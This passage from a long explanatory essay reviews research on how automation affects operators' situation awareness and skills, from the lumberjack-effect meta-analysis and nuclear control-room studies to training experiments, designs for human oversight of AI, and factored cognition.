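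Participants with automation could report the basic facts of the journey about as well as those without it, but they did worse on questions that tested whether they understood what those facts meant, and worst after full automation. The Boeing 747 pilots who looked at a mode label without acting on it may have had the same problem.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including wandering attention, excessive trust, and poorer feedback from the machine, but concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive work. Similarly, people in memory experiments remember a word better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. Someone who watches a program choose a route can take in the weather, the traffic and the time without connecting them, as they would have to if they chose the route themselves.

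This was a small, artificial task. The students had nothing else to do and little to lose, and a slower decision is not necessarily a worse one. In a later experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*) had 30 people share a changing control task with a computer in various ways. When the computer selected which option to pursue, SA went up and workload went down. People recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. The SA result complicates the explanation, because if passive watching were the only cause, handing over the choice should have reduced SA too.

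### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments to test what Wickens called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. On this view, more automation improves performance while it works but makes matters worse when it fails.

To compare experiments on different tasks, the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation. A task has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later one. In the computer hall, software could highlight an odd reading, diagnose a leak, recommend closing a branch of the pipe, or close the branch itself.

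The team then measured whether the rankings for automation and for performance ran in the same direction, using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with four degrees of automation has six pairs to compare. If more automation goes with worse recovery in five of them and better recovery in one, tau is (1 − 5) ÷ 6, or about −0.67. A perfect match gives 1 and a perfect reversal gives −1. The averages came out as follows:

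| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The routine benefit is the best supported of these results. The evidence on situation awareness is much weaker. Situation awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change detectably in four and rose in two, and the average effect only just reached statistical significance.

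Designers best remember the team's finding about the step from analysing information to choosing an action. The team separately analysed six experiments that compared systems on either side of that step and found a much sharper trade-off, with an average tau of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. The advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the same Berlin group. The six also did not include Endsley and Kaber's experiment, in which SA rose when the computer chose the action.

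The team treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a real effect in a small experiment could count as zero. Students served as participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback.

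None of the 18 experiments gave participants practice with the automation's failures before the test. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, adds that experimenters, himself included, usually make the automation fail at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when or why. He has observed that experienced people in aviation and defence learn which conditions the automation handles poorly and watch it more closely in them. The meta-analysis therefore mostly describes people who had little chance to learn what might have protected them.

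### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would carry over to professional work. They argued in 2018, following Perrow, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so data from simple tasks may not predict what happens in complex systems. They preferred to study complex work directly and build design principles from what they found.

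Their main evidence comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Eight three-person crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control room simulator. A computer system helped them carry out written procedures, and each crew used it at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual work.

In each session the crew spent about half an hour testing the reactor's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The right response was to shut a block valve on the same line, a step that the Three Mile Island crew took more than two hours to find. Later the experimenters added another fault, such as a leak or an electrical failure, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown, and each time the stuck valve caused trouble again.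 Some crews discovered the block valve, some tried less useful remedies and some never solved the problem.

Under the lumberjack model, crews with more automation should have had lower situation awareness, lighter workloads and more trouble with the valve. Their situation awareness scores rose instead, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no reliable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about the model.

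Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the model, because the valve had failed while the automation kept working. If a reliable assistant helps a crew manage a broken valve, more assistance ought to help more. A proper test would have had the assistant stop working or recommend a wrong step. The study also did not measure performance when everything worked, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

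They also objected to the measure of SA. After each session, the operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that someone can know a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They thought the scores might reflect general knowledge of the plant, which is part of the operator's mental model. They seem right about what the ratings measured, but general knowledge doesn't explain the result. The same crews worked at all four degrees of automation in random order, so their general knowledge should have been much the same at each. Endsley objected that by the end of a session, the operators may have worked out what they had failed to understand when it mattered.

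Skraaning and Jamieson answered that stopping the simulation would have disrupted realistic work, and that no measure of situation awareness has been adequately validated for process plants. Both are reasonable grounds for choosing the measure they used, but neither makes its result easier to interpret.

The small number of crews was another weakness. With eight crews, a simple comparison between two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the effect is large, slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that the original study may have been underpowered. They added data from two more scenarios and again found nothing close to a significant effect on response time or task performance. A large loss of performance in that control room is therefore unlikely, but they could still have missed a modest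 one.

The operators thought that more automation left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed, and unfamiliarity or dislike of the new system could explain them. Loft disagreed, arguing that experts often know when a way of working leaves them too little capacity to handle a surprise, even if they get through the test. But people judge their own situation awareness badly, so the ratings cannot resolve the dispute either.

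Professional operators have rarely taken part in such experiments. In another study that did include them, 20 air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. Compared with working unaided, they did better when the aid worked and somewhat worse when it missed a conflict, but the second difference could easily have been due to chance. Endsley reads this as weak support for the lumberjack effect, while the meta-analysis had to count it as no effect. The evidence suggests that automation can weaken understanding in simple tasks, but nobody yet knows how much it weakens the understanding of well-trained crews.

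### What counts as a failure

The argument over the valve became an argument about what "automation failure" means. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that many experimenters defined failure too narrowly, as the sudden and unexplained loss of an automatic function, and that others defined it so broadly that any unexpected behaviour counted, which left researchers unsure what they were testing.

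The nuclear study shows why the definition of automation failure matters. The stuck valve left a condition unmet, so the procedure system could not go on to its next step. Its software was working correctly, but it could no longer finish the job for the crew. Wickens and colleagues call this a fault in the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson call it a systemic failure, in which automation goes wrong because of something it depends on, such as a sensor, another machine or the process it controls. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a clearer example, since MCAS responded as designed to a false sensor reading. Endsley, who disagreed with Skraaning and Jamieson about almost everything else, accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic test of automation failure.

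They separated systemic failures from elementary ones, such as a loss of power or a programming error, and from breakdowns in how people and automation work together, such as hidden modes. An operator who knows only the automation can often recognise an elementary failure, but has to know what the automation relies on to recognise a systemic one. Experiments that leave out systemic failures therefore miss the cases where system-level knowledge should help most.

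Experiments often seem to leave out systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and sorted 93 failure events by type. Most of the events involved unexpected or hidden modes, and only two studies used systemic failures. In the 15 published responses to Skraaning and Jamieson, no one defended the usual choice of failures as realistic.

Respondents were more critical of the categories themselves. Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people react differently to each kind of failure, and Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this still needed testing. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when, as on Asiana 214, it is performing as designed.

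Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to go further and study how a whole group of people and machines responds to a failure. This is difficult because experimenters can jam a valve more easily than they can reproduce an airline's training budget or a memo that a manufacturer ignored. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, also discussed how the idea of automation failure changes as researchers widen the boundaries of the system. She worried that others might use the categories to blame operators, even if the people who created the categories did not intend this.

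### Is "loss of situation awareness" an explanation?

Psychologists have worried about blame and circular reasoning since situation awareness (SA) became popular. John Flach warned in 1995 that attributing an error to lost SA could merely rename the error. Investigators infer from a crew's error that it lost SA, then use the loss of SA to explain the error.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel developed this criticism in 2004. They compared terms such as "loss of situation awareness" and "complacency" to folk psychology, because these terms replace one label with another without describing a mechanism, and because it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove them wrong. They also thought the terms encouraged hindsight. An investigator who knows how events turned out can always find an instrument reading that the crew should have noticed, so saying the crew "lost situation awareness" means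 only that they did not know what the investigator knows now.

Some of the evidence for the lumberjack effect has this weakness. Endsley classed 58 per cent of a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving SA or out-of-the-loop problems. The judgements were made after the event, and a list of only cases where something went wrong cannot show that automation made such cases more common. Even the 2014 meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice, as signs of low SA, so in those experiments SA could not independently explain the errors.

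Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness (SA) in 2008. They argued that SA is distinct from both performance and general knowledge. A pilot with good SA may still choose badly, for example, and one with poor SA may be lucky. They also argued that researchers can measure SA against a "ground truth", the actual state of the world at that moment, for instance by checking whether a pilot knows the aircraft's altitude.

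This answers Flach's objection when researchers measure SA before the outcome is known. If operators who score badly during a freeze later recover more slowly from a failure, their scores predicted the slower recovery, and that prediction could have been wrong. Endsley and Kiris found a link of this kind. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from a committee that Endsley chaired, cites her finding of 47 studies in which SA predicted performance. That count would be stronger evidence if we also knew how many studies looked for such a link and found none.

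The defence doesn't help an accident investigator, who has no SAGAT scores. The crew of Asiana 214 did lose awareness of their airspeed, but saying so explains very little. It is more useful to know that the captain misunderstood HOLD mode and that his manuals had described it poorly. Either claim could have been false, and both describe problems that somebody could fix.

### Awareness spread across people and equipment

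A rival theory holds that psychologists are wrong to look for awareness only in the operator's head. In 1995 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how an airliner's cockpit stores speeds for its crew. Before landing, the crew look up the right speed for each flap setting and slide small markers to those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. A pilot can then compare the needle with a marker instead of remembering the number. If an experimenter blanked the dial and asked for the speed, the pilot might get it wrong, yet still fly the approach perfectly with the dial visible.

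Neville Stanton and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of distributed situation awareness in 2006. They treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people, documents and instruments. Its members can understand the situation differently as long as their understandings are compatible, and each can get missing information from the others when necessary. To study it, researchers record who passes what information to whom and look for missing or broken links. The Berkeley group's account of aircraft carriers is similar.

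The theory describes a Patriot battery well. Testing the memories of the crew who shot down the Tornado would not have revealed that they lacked a data link. The theory also gives less reason to teach every operator the whole system, since operators may only need to know who has the information they lack.

But information can exist in a system without helping anyone, like the readings on the hidden drain-tank gauges at Three Mile Island. The National Academies use Endsley's definition of team situation awareness, which requires each member to have the awareness their own job demands, so a colleague's knowledge is not enough if the person who needs it lacks it. The two theories are easier to reconcile than their supporters' arguments suggest, because researchers can trace how information moves and also check whether it reaches the people who need it. Somebody still has to know enough to ask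 for the information, and Ines would not.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley concluded from the research in 2017 that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She called this the automation conundrum. Bainbridge had made a similar point about skill and training. Endsley added that improving the automation makes the problem worse, because people sensibly stop watching something that rarely goes wrong.

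Some invented figures show what this does and does not imply:

chance of an unrecovered failure = chance that the automation fails × chance that the operator does not recover

Suppose the automation fails once in 100 jobs and the operator misses one failure in ten, so one job in 1,000 goes wrong. Engineers then make the automation ten times as reliable, but the operator grows less attentive and misses half of the failures. Even so, only one job in 2,000 now goes wrong. The conundrum is therefore a strong argument against a safety case that assumes the operator will still catch nine failures in ten, but not against better automation in general. This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, though the ones that remain after years of improvement may be the strangest and hardest to recover from.

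Endsley expects AI to make the conundrum worse. Systems that learn from data have no written rules for an operator to study, and even their developers may not know which features of a situation the systems respond to. An update can also change how a system behaves, so an operator's mental model may become wrong without the operator noticing. People could compensate by paying closer attention when their awareness is low, but only if they can tell that it is low. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46 per cent believed that the car's Autopilot improved their SA, and 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, because a driver with less to do can look around more at some moments and stop paying attention at others.

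### Awareness when the machine is a teammate

The National Academies' committee extended SA to teams in which work passes back and forth between a person and an AI system. The person must be aware of the task, including the current goals and who is responsible for what. They must also be aware of what the AI is doing, how far it has got and how reliable it is in this situation. Finally, they must be aware of their own state, for example whether they are too tired or busy to take over. The committee suggested that AI systems may need the same three kinds of awareness. If an AI ran the cooling in the computer hall, Karl would have to know whether he or the AI was currently responsible for the valves, a question he never had to ask about a pump.

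The committee presented much of this as research questions, including how much awareness team members need to share. It also acknowledged that some AI works too fast for anyone to step in before an error happens. In those cases, a person can only switch the system off or change how it behaves in future.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply the three levels of situation awareness to what an AI system should explain: what it did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in a similar case. They propose using SAGAT to check whether people have understood. This is a better test than asking whether they liked the explanation. They also warn that irrelevant detail can confuse people and add to their workload, so a longer explanation may reduce their understanding.

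So far, few studies seem to have tested the conundrum directly with current AI. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, examined 12 articles on oversight and found much advice about making systems transparent. One of the articles reported that people in automated vehicles may need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that AI advice often replaces a person's analysis instead of supporting it as intended, which turns the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. This resembles Endsley and Kiris's 1995 explanation, but it is an argument, not an experimental result. For partly automated cars, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual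 Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and others did not.

Medicine supplies some evidence about skill, the other half of the out-of-the-loop problem. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors were experienced and were treating real patients. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the clinics' workload could account for some of the drop.

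## Experiments on what operators should be told: rules, workings and purpose

If automation weakens people's understanding of their work, an employer could try to restore it by teaching them how the system works. Researchers have tested this by training one group only in the steps for operating a machine and another in how the machine works, then comparing their performance. The results depend heavily on what the trainers explain about how the machine works.

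### A control panel from Star Trek

The best-known demonstration that such an explanation can help is Kieras and Bovair's *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; journal version 1984). Participants used a control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights, and had to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

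Another twenty people began by learning that the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship Enterprise. A diagram showed power flowing from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator supplied the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button. They had to pass a test on the diagram before practising the same procedures as the rote group.

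| | Learned by rote | Learned the diagram first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after one week | 71% | 78% |
| Shortcuts taken after one week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The shortcuts were possible because Kieras and Bovair had put pointless steps into four of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stayed dark when the power came on, nothing further along could work. A learner who understood this could report the failure at once instead of going through the remaining steps.

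The lesson on the diagram took 1,141 seconds on average, and it saved 76 seconds on each of the ten procedures, so:

extra training time = 1,141 − (10 × 76) = 381 seconds

The group that learned the diagram therefore spent about six minutes longer in training. At the same average saving per procedure, the lesson would have saved as much training time as it took if there had been about 15 procedures to learn, though most of the saving came from three of the ten. For this panel, the lesson was worth teaching only if the employer valued better memory or more efficient work.

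The diagram also made people more likely to decide that the device was broken without pressing the firing button. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire, which meant that the phasers had failed and switching to the other accumulator could not help. About 80 per cent of the diagram group and 90 per cent of the rote group tried it anyway. Like the pilots who could recite how the autothrottle worked, these members of the diagram group knew the relevant fact but did not use it.

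Kieras and Bovair suspected that the diagram helped because people could work out the procedures from it. To test this, they asked ten more people to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the diagram needed an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which took at least seven. Four of the five without it started with a procedure that took five actions, and they needed an average of 26 to find it. Some of them concluded that the device was random or that the experimenter was tricking them.

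The people without the diagram eventually caught up. On their first pass through the malfunctions they tried about 23 actions per malfunction, against nine for the people who had it, but by their third pass they needed only eight. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn a panel that can't hurt anyone, but it would be a bad way to learn which valve to close in a flooding computer hall.

### Which explanation helped

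The Star Trek lesson combined an entertaining story, some invented physics and a description of what each control did. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports an experiment that separated these parts. Its 30 participants again had to discover how to work the panel.

One group got no explanation. A second read about the phasers' purpose and physics, including matter, antimatter and energy storage, but nothing about the controls. A third learned how the controls directed the power but not the purpose or physics, so the phaser bank was called a "pulser" and given no stated use. The fourth group got both explanations.

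| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the controls | 24.3 actions | 17.7 actions |
| Information about the controls | 6.3 actions | 6.3 actions |

Nearly all the benefit came from knowing which control affected which part of the power's path. The story may have helped a little when people had nothing else, but each of those groups had only five members, so chance could explain the gap.

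For the computer hall, this suggests that trainers should tell Ines which valves feed which cabinets before they tell her how a refrigerator works. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether she needs to know what the hall is for, because all the participants knew their immediate goal was to make the light flash, and none had to decide whether firing the phasers was a good idea. If restarting a pump would flood the hall, an operator has to question the goal as well as work out how to achieve it.

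Kieras and Bovair did not think every operator needs a model of the machine. Almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network connects a call, because the procedures are few and the phone makes them fairly obvious. They expected a model to help people learn an unfamiliar device, deal with a malfunction, pursue a new goal, find a more efficient method or reconstruct a procedure they had partly forgotten. A model that is too complicated or learned incorrectly might make people perform worse.

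### When theory doesn't help people find faults

In a 1985 review of research on troubleshooting, Nancy Morris and William Rouse found that teaching people theory alone often did not make them better at finding faults. This fits the phaser experiments quite well, because the group that read about antimatter had received theory alone.

Morris and Rouse distinguished four ways to train a troubleshooter: teaching the theory behind the system, providing practice, guiding trainees in using what they know about it, and giving them rules to follow. Theory and guided use of knowledge may draw on the same facts. A trainer could teach Ines the theory that flowing water carries heat, but she would learn to get from a reading to a fault only if the trainer showed her a low temperature rise and asked what might have caused it.

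Results for unfamiliar faults, where understanding ought to matter most, are mixed. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, cite two studies from the 1970s in which people with procedural instructions did at least as well as people who had learned the system's principles, even on unfamiliar faults. But they also cite a 1988 experiment by Patrick and Haines in which people who had heard a "technical story" about the components diagnosed unfamiliar faults better than people who had learned diagnostic rules. The two groups did equally well on familiar faults.

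Part of the disagreement may come from the word "rule", which covers both specific and general instructions. "If the light is red, restart the pump" applies to one symptom. "If several things fail together, look for something they all depend on" applies to almost any plant, and operators can use it on a fault that nobody has seen before. A good general rule contains some of its author's understanding of the system, as did the symptom-based procedures introduced after Three Mile Island.

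### Six hours with a spacecraft's air supply

Sauer and colleagues then used a harder task to compare giving operators rules with explaining how the system works. Their Cabin Air Management System is a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support. Automatic controllers regulate the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity. These affect one another, so correcting one can disturb the others. The operator watches the controllers, diagnoses faults, takes manual control when necessary and orders repairs.

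Twenty-five university students and staff, mostly engineers and chemists, trained for about six hours and practised the same faults. In the procedure group, the instructor told trainees to follow a fault-finding guide and declined to explain how the subsystems affected each other. In the system group, trainees had to predict each fault's effects and afterwards explain what had happened, and the instructor challenged their mistakes. Both groups kept the guide during the tests.

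Each test lasted an hour and included faults the operators had practised, new faults of a similar kind and failures that disabled part of the control panel. In a panel failure, the operator had to find an indirect remedy, such as cooling the cabin by letting in liquid nitrogen. The researchers repeated the test eight months later with the 17 people who could still attend. This table gives their results, with the first test before the arrow and the second after it.

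| | System group | Procedure group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings outside safe limits, practised faults | 0.7% → 0.9% of the time | 0.1% → 0.9% |
| Readings outside safe limits, new faults | 1.5% → 1.4% | 3.3% → 2.4% |
| Readings outside safe limits, panel failures | 12.4% → 5.2% | 13.3% → 7.1% |
| Time to identify a fault | 109 → 113 seconds | 92 → 131 seconds |
| Knowledge of the system, out of 6 | 2.6 → 3.3 | 0.7 → 1.8 |

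The system group clearly knew more. It also did slightly better on new faults and panel failures, as the researchers had predicted, but those differences could have been due to chance. With so few people, the experiment had only a 12 to 52 per cent chance of detecting the effects it looked for, depending on the comparison, so the lack of a clear difference in performance is weak evidence that the two kinds of training are equally good.

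The difference between the groups was clearer after eight months. The procedure group was faster at identifying faults at first but had slowed by about 40 seconds, while the system group had hardly slowed. People who understand a system may be able to work out a forgotten step, as Kieras and Bovair had suggested, while people who learned only the procedure have to look it up. The procedure group's diagnoses were about as accurate as before, perhaps because the guide was still on the desk.

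Both groups controlled panel failures much better after eight months without practice, which is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's warning that unused knowledge fades. The most likely reason is that the researchers had questioned everyone about those failures after the first session. The researchers gave no solutions, but people may have started thinking about the failures and come to believe that a solution existed because of the questions.

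The researchers also examined why the system group's extra knowledge had not helped it more. Its members sometimes switched more subsystems to manual than they could handle, and sometimes intervened when the automation would have worked without them. The training may have made them overconfident, although the researchers did not measure confidence. During panel failures, the system group also forgot to record 31 per cent of the routine tank readings, compared with 9 per cent for the procedure group.

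### The same training under noise

*Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) reported a three-hour session on the same simulator, with noise during the middle hour. This time the system group did control the spacecraft's air better, especially when faults were complex or unfamiliar. The procedure group did better on the lower-priority tasks, and the noise disturbed that group less.

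These two papers probably describe the same people, and are therefore best counted as one experiment. The first test in the 2000 paper was also the opening hour of a three-hour session with noise in the middle, and the 2000 paper states that the effects of noise would be published separately. The longer session, and the eight people who did not return for the later test, may explain why the advantage of system training appears only in the 2007 paper.

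Six hours of either training cost the employer about the same, but reasoning about the system later took up more of the operators' attention. Someone working out how nitrogen affects temperature, for example, has less attention left for a tank reading. Hockey and colleagues recommend teaching operators in safety-critical jobs to use both procedures and knowledge of the system. Karl already uses both. He restarts the pump by rule on ordinary days and thinks about the water only when something looks wrong.

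### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Operators also have to know how their automated aid fails. Hawley wanted Patriot crews to learn this, and Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tested a simple way to teach it. They gave the spacecraft simulator an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a remedy. They let some trainees experience the aid's mistakes and only warned the others that it could make them.

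In the group's first experiment, with 24 people, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had received only the warning. But they did not watch the spacecraft any more closely when the aid was silent, so they were still relying on it to detect problems.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault. Engineering students spent two four-hour sessions on the task. All of them were told that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter made sure they realised it. In the test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault.

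Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in practice. To provide that practice, the trainers only had to switch off two alarms in a course they were already running. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well. The first group had apparently learned from a single real failure what the others had learned in training, but in a spacecraft the first real failure might be too late to learn it.

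On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. Seventy-four per cent of the students followed it, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. Those who caught the error had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who followed the aid had checked 49 per cent. Yet a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it, so a rule telling them to check more would not have helped them.

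Trainees therefore seem to learn only about the failures they meet, so a course would have to include each important way an aid can fail. This takes some planning for an aid with two functions, and far more for a general AI system that can fail in ways its developers have not listed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the wider research, concludes more pessimistically that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, even among experts. The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate". Cutting missed faults from 80 per cent to 18 is a large improvement, but an employer who needs nearly every fault caught would need something besides training.

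### Telling people what the work is for

The most famous evidence for telling people the purpose of their work is an anecdote from a 1975 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. He described the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos during the Second World War. The Army had chosen them for their engineering ability but told them nothing, so they punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant. They worked slowly. Feynman took over the group and got permission to tell them that they were helping to design a bomb, and what the calculations were for.

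He recalled that they were transformed. They worked at night, needed little supervision and invented better methods. The group had finished three problems in nine months, and it now finished nine in three months:

increase in speed = (9 ÷ 3) ÷ (3 ÷ 9) = 9 times

Feynman was telling a good story 30 years later, and more had changed than the staff's knowledge of the work's purpose. The group had a new and unusually able manager. It had also found a way to run several problems through the machines at once, which would have sped up the work whatever the staff knew. Perhaps they would never have looked for such improvements without knowing the purpose, but we can't tell that from the anecdote.

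In the same lecture, Feynman described visiting a uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store. They did not know that much less is enough for a chain reaction when the uranium is dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons. The Army was reluctant to tell the plant's staff more. Feynman argued that the staff could not follow safety rules reliably unless they understood the danger, and after he explained it, the engineers redesigned the plant. This story is also a recollection, but it makes a stronger case for teaching operators because Feynman identified the exact fact they lacked and what could have happened without it.

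Controlled experiments on telling workers the purpose of a task have mostly measured effort. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner paid about 2,500 online workers to mark objects in images. They told some workers they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers and gave others no context. The workers who knew the purpose were more likely to take the job and marked more images, but no more accurately. A third group was told the researchers would throw its work away, and it was less accurate.

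This is encouraging for an employer who wants more images marked, but an operator's main problem is usually noticing the one reading that matters, and being told of a worthy purpose did not make the image markers more accurate. However, their task gave them no chance to use what they had been told. Knowing that the images showed tumours did not help them find the edge of a cell, but Ines could use the fact that a pump protects a hospital's records to decide to leave it off.

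Overseers also need to know what their interventions achieve. Suppose a tutor oversees an AI learning assistant and corrects its explanations, but never learns whether the students understood them. The tutor has little reason to keep correcting and no way to get better at it. Bainbridge thought operators develop working knowledge only through use and feedback, and this tutor would get no feedback.

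Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran into a related difficulty when they asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers:

time for each answer = 1,200 ÷ 82 ≈ 15 seconds

Many of them tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline cases where a student's mark could be unfair. In discussions afterwards, they asked for a clear account of their responsibilities, more insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the grading and contact with other overseers.

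Faas and colleagues connect these requests to research on work design, which studies how a job's content and organisation affect the person doing it. They use the SMART model, in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. A job approving a machine's output could easily fail on most of these. The participants sketched better screens on paper, and the researchers turned the results into 12 considerations for designers. Nobody has yet shown that overseers with such screens catch more errors, though it is reasonable to expect a bored and frustrated person to miss some.

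### Splitting a judgement among people who see only a part

Factored cognition is a very different proposal, in which no one has to understand the whole. The idea is that people can answer a large question by dividing it into small ones, each of which someone can answer without knowing much about the rest. A person who receives a question breaks it into parts and sends them to other people, who may divide them again. Each person sees only their own question and the answers that come back. The answers pass upwards until the first person can combine them.

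Ought, a nonprofit research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, began testing this in the late 2010s out of an interest in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who researched how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, had proposed training methods that depend on something similar. If people can check every small step of an AI's work, they may be able to supervise work that none of them could judge as a whole.

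In the computer hall, the large question might be "Should we restart the pump?" One person could report whether the refill meter was turning, another could explain why an intact loop might need refilling, and a third could list what stands near the pipes. None of them would need Karl's knowledge, but thinking to ask about the refill meter takes knowledge of the whole system. Supporters reply that people can divide this task too, by first asking "What could make a pump stop?"

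In its relay programming experiments, Ought gave a programming puzzle to a chain of people. Each person worked on it once, for ten minutes, and the next had only the code and notes left by earlier participants. Some chains solved their puzzles, so people can make progress on a problem that none of them has time to understand fully. Ought treated the results as preliminary.

A relay loses time at every handover. Suppose a puzzle takes one programmer an hour, and each member of a relay needs four of their ten minutes to read the earlier work. That leaves six minutes for new work, so the relay needs about ten people and 100 minutes. Good notes reduce the loss, but they take time to write, and the writer has to guess what a stranger will need to know.

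Ought next tested whether people could evaluate an argument one step at a time. In experiments it published in January 2020, participants made claims about film reviews and supported them with structured arguments, some deliberately misleading. The judges had not read the reviews, and each saw only a small piece of an argument. Their combined verdicts exposed some of the bad arguments but were sometimes wrong. A judge who sees only one step can find it sound without knowing what the argument leaves out.

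Even reliable judges have trouble with long arguments. If one wrong step ruins the result and mistakes are independent:

chance that the whole answer is right = (chance that each step is right) ^ (number of steps)

If a single judge who is right 99.9 per cent of the time decides each step, an answer that takes 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. Asking three judges about each step and taking the majority raises that to more than 99 per cent, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If three operators had all learned the same wrong thing about a level gauge, as the crews trained for Three Mile Island did, a majority vote would not correct their mistake.

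### What became of factored cognition

Most later work has given the small pieces to language models. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. People could judge each summary against the text it covered without reading the whole book. About 5 per cent of the finished summaries were as good as those written by people who had read the book. Many of the others read like lists of events, probably because nobody in the process decided what the story was about.

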